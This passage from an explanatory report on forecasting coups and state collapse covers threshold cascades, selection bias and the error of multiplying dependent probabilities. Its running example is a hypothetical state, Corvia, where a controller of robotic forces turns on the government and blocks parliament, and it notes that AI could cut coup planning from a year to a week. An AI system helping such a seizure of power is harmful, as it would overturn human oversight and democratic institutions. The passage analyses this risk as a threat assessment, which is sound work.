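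The threshold model barely narrows the range, because the cascade runs in only five of the nine cases. The machines give the controller one advantage over human plotters, since a fifth of the force will not hesitate in the first hour. A 25 to 85 percent chance of collapse seems reasonable, with a best guess of 55 percent. Even this wide range gives Corvia good reason to install an off switch before arguing about the exact figure.

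In the five cases where the cascade runs, it passes half in two to eight rounds, which take between 40 minutes and 24 hours. The assessor might extend the upper end to two days, because the true tipping point could be just below 20 percent, where cascades are slow. Corvia is the only one of the three states where a collapse in under two hours is a serious possibility, and even there most of the time is spent waiting for people.

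### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat the leader's removal as the collapse. Soon after Ali Khamenei's death, Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, declared the end of the Islamic Republic, but he later acknowledged that the death was not "the end". Meanwhile, the security forces were shooting at people who had come out to celebrate, so they were plainly still working for the government. A forecast probably contains this error if all its evidence is about the leader and the forecaster can't name a unit that would stop obeying.

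Another error is to time only the overt phase and present the result as the length of the whole attempt. Singh told Democracy Paradox about plotters who explained convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. Singh later learned that some had begun plotting, or at least considering it, years earlier. An estimate in hours with no date for the first preparation is a sign of this error. If AI cut a year of plotting to a week, the overt phase would look the same, but the government would lose nearly all its chance of a warning.

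Forecasters also tend to choose famous collapses. The Cline Center lists more failed attempts and conspiracies than successful coups, so someone who reads only about the successes will overestimate how often coups work. Luck makes such a selection even more misleading. Granovetter imagined a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent of the crowd, so that a perfectly typical crowd of 100 would all riot. But in crowds drawn at random from that city, more than half the time either nobody riots or only one person does. A researcher who studied only the full riots would look for something special about those crowds, even though they differed from the others only by chance. If every example in a forecast ends in collapse, the assessor should ask for cases that began the same way but didn't end in collapse.

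The last error is to multiply the probabilities of a scenario's steps as if the steps were independent. The steps can share a cause, such as a major war, and one can lead to another. Suppose Corvia's controller has a 30 percent chance of turning on the government, parliament has a 30 percent chance of being unable to meet, and the soldiers have a 30 percent chance of standing aside. Multiplying these gives less than 3 percent. But a controller who has turned can send robots to block parliament, and soldiers who hear nothing from parliament are more likely to stand aside. If each later step has an 80 percent chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is 19 percent.

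The same mistake can occur with historical rates. Baker and colleagues treat the decision to attempt a coup and its chance of success as results of the same situation, so a change that raises one may raise the other. If a crisis doubles both the yearly chance of an attempt, from 2 to 4 percent, and the chance that it succeeds, from 20 to 40 percent, the yearly risk of a successful coup rises fourfold, from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. An assessor can usually spot this error by looking for a long list of probabilities with no mention of anything that could change several at once.
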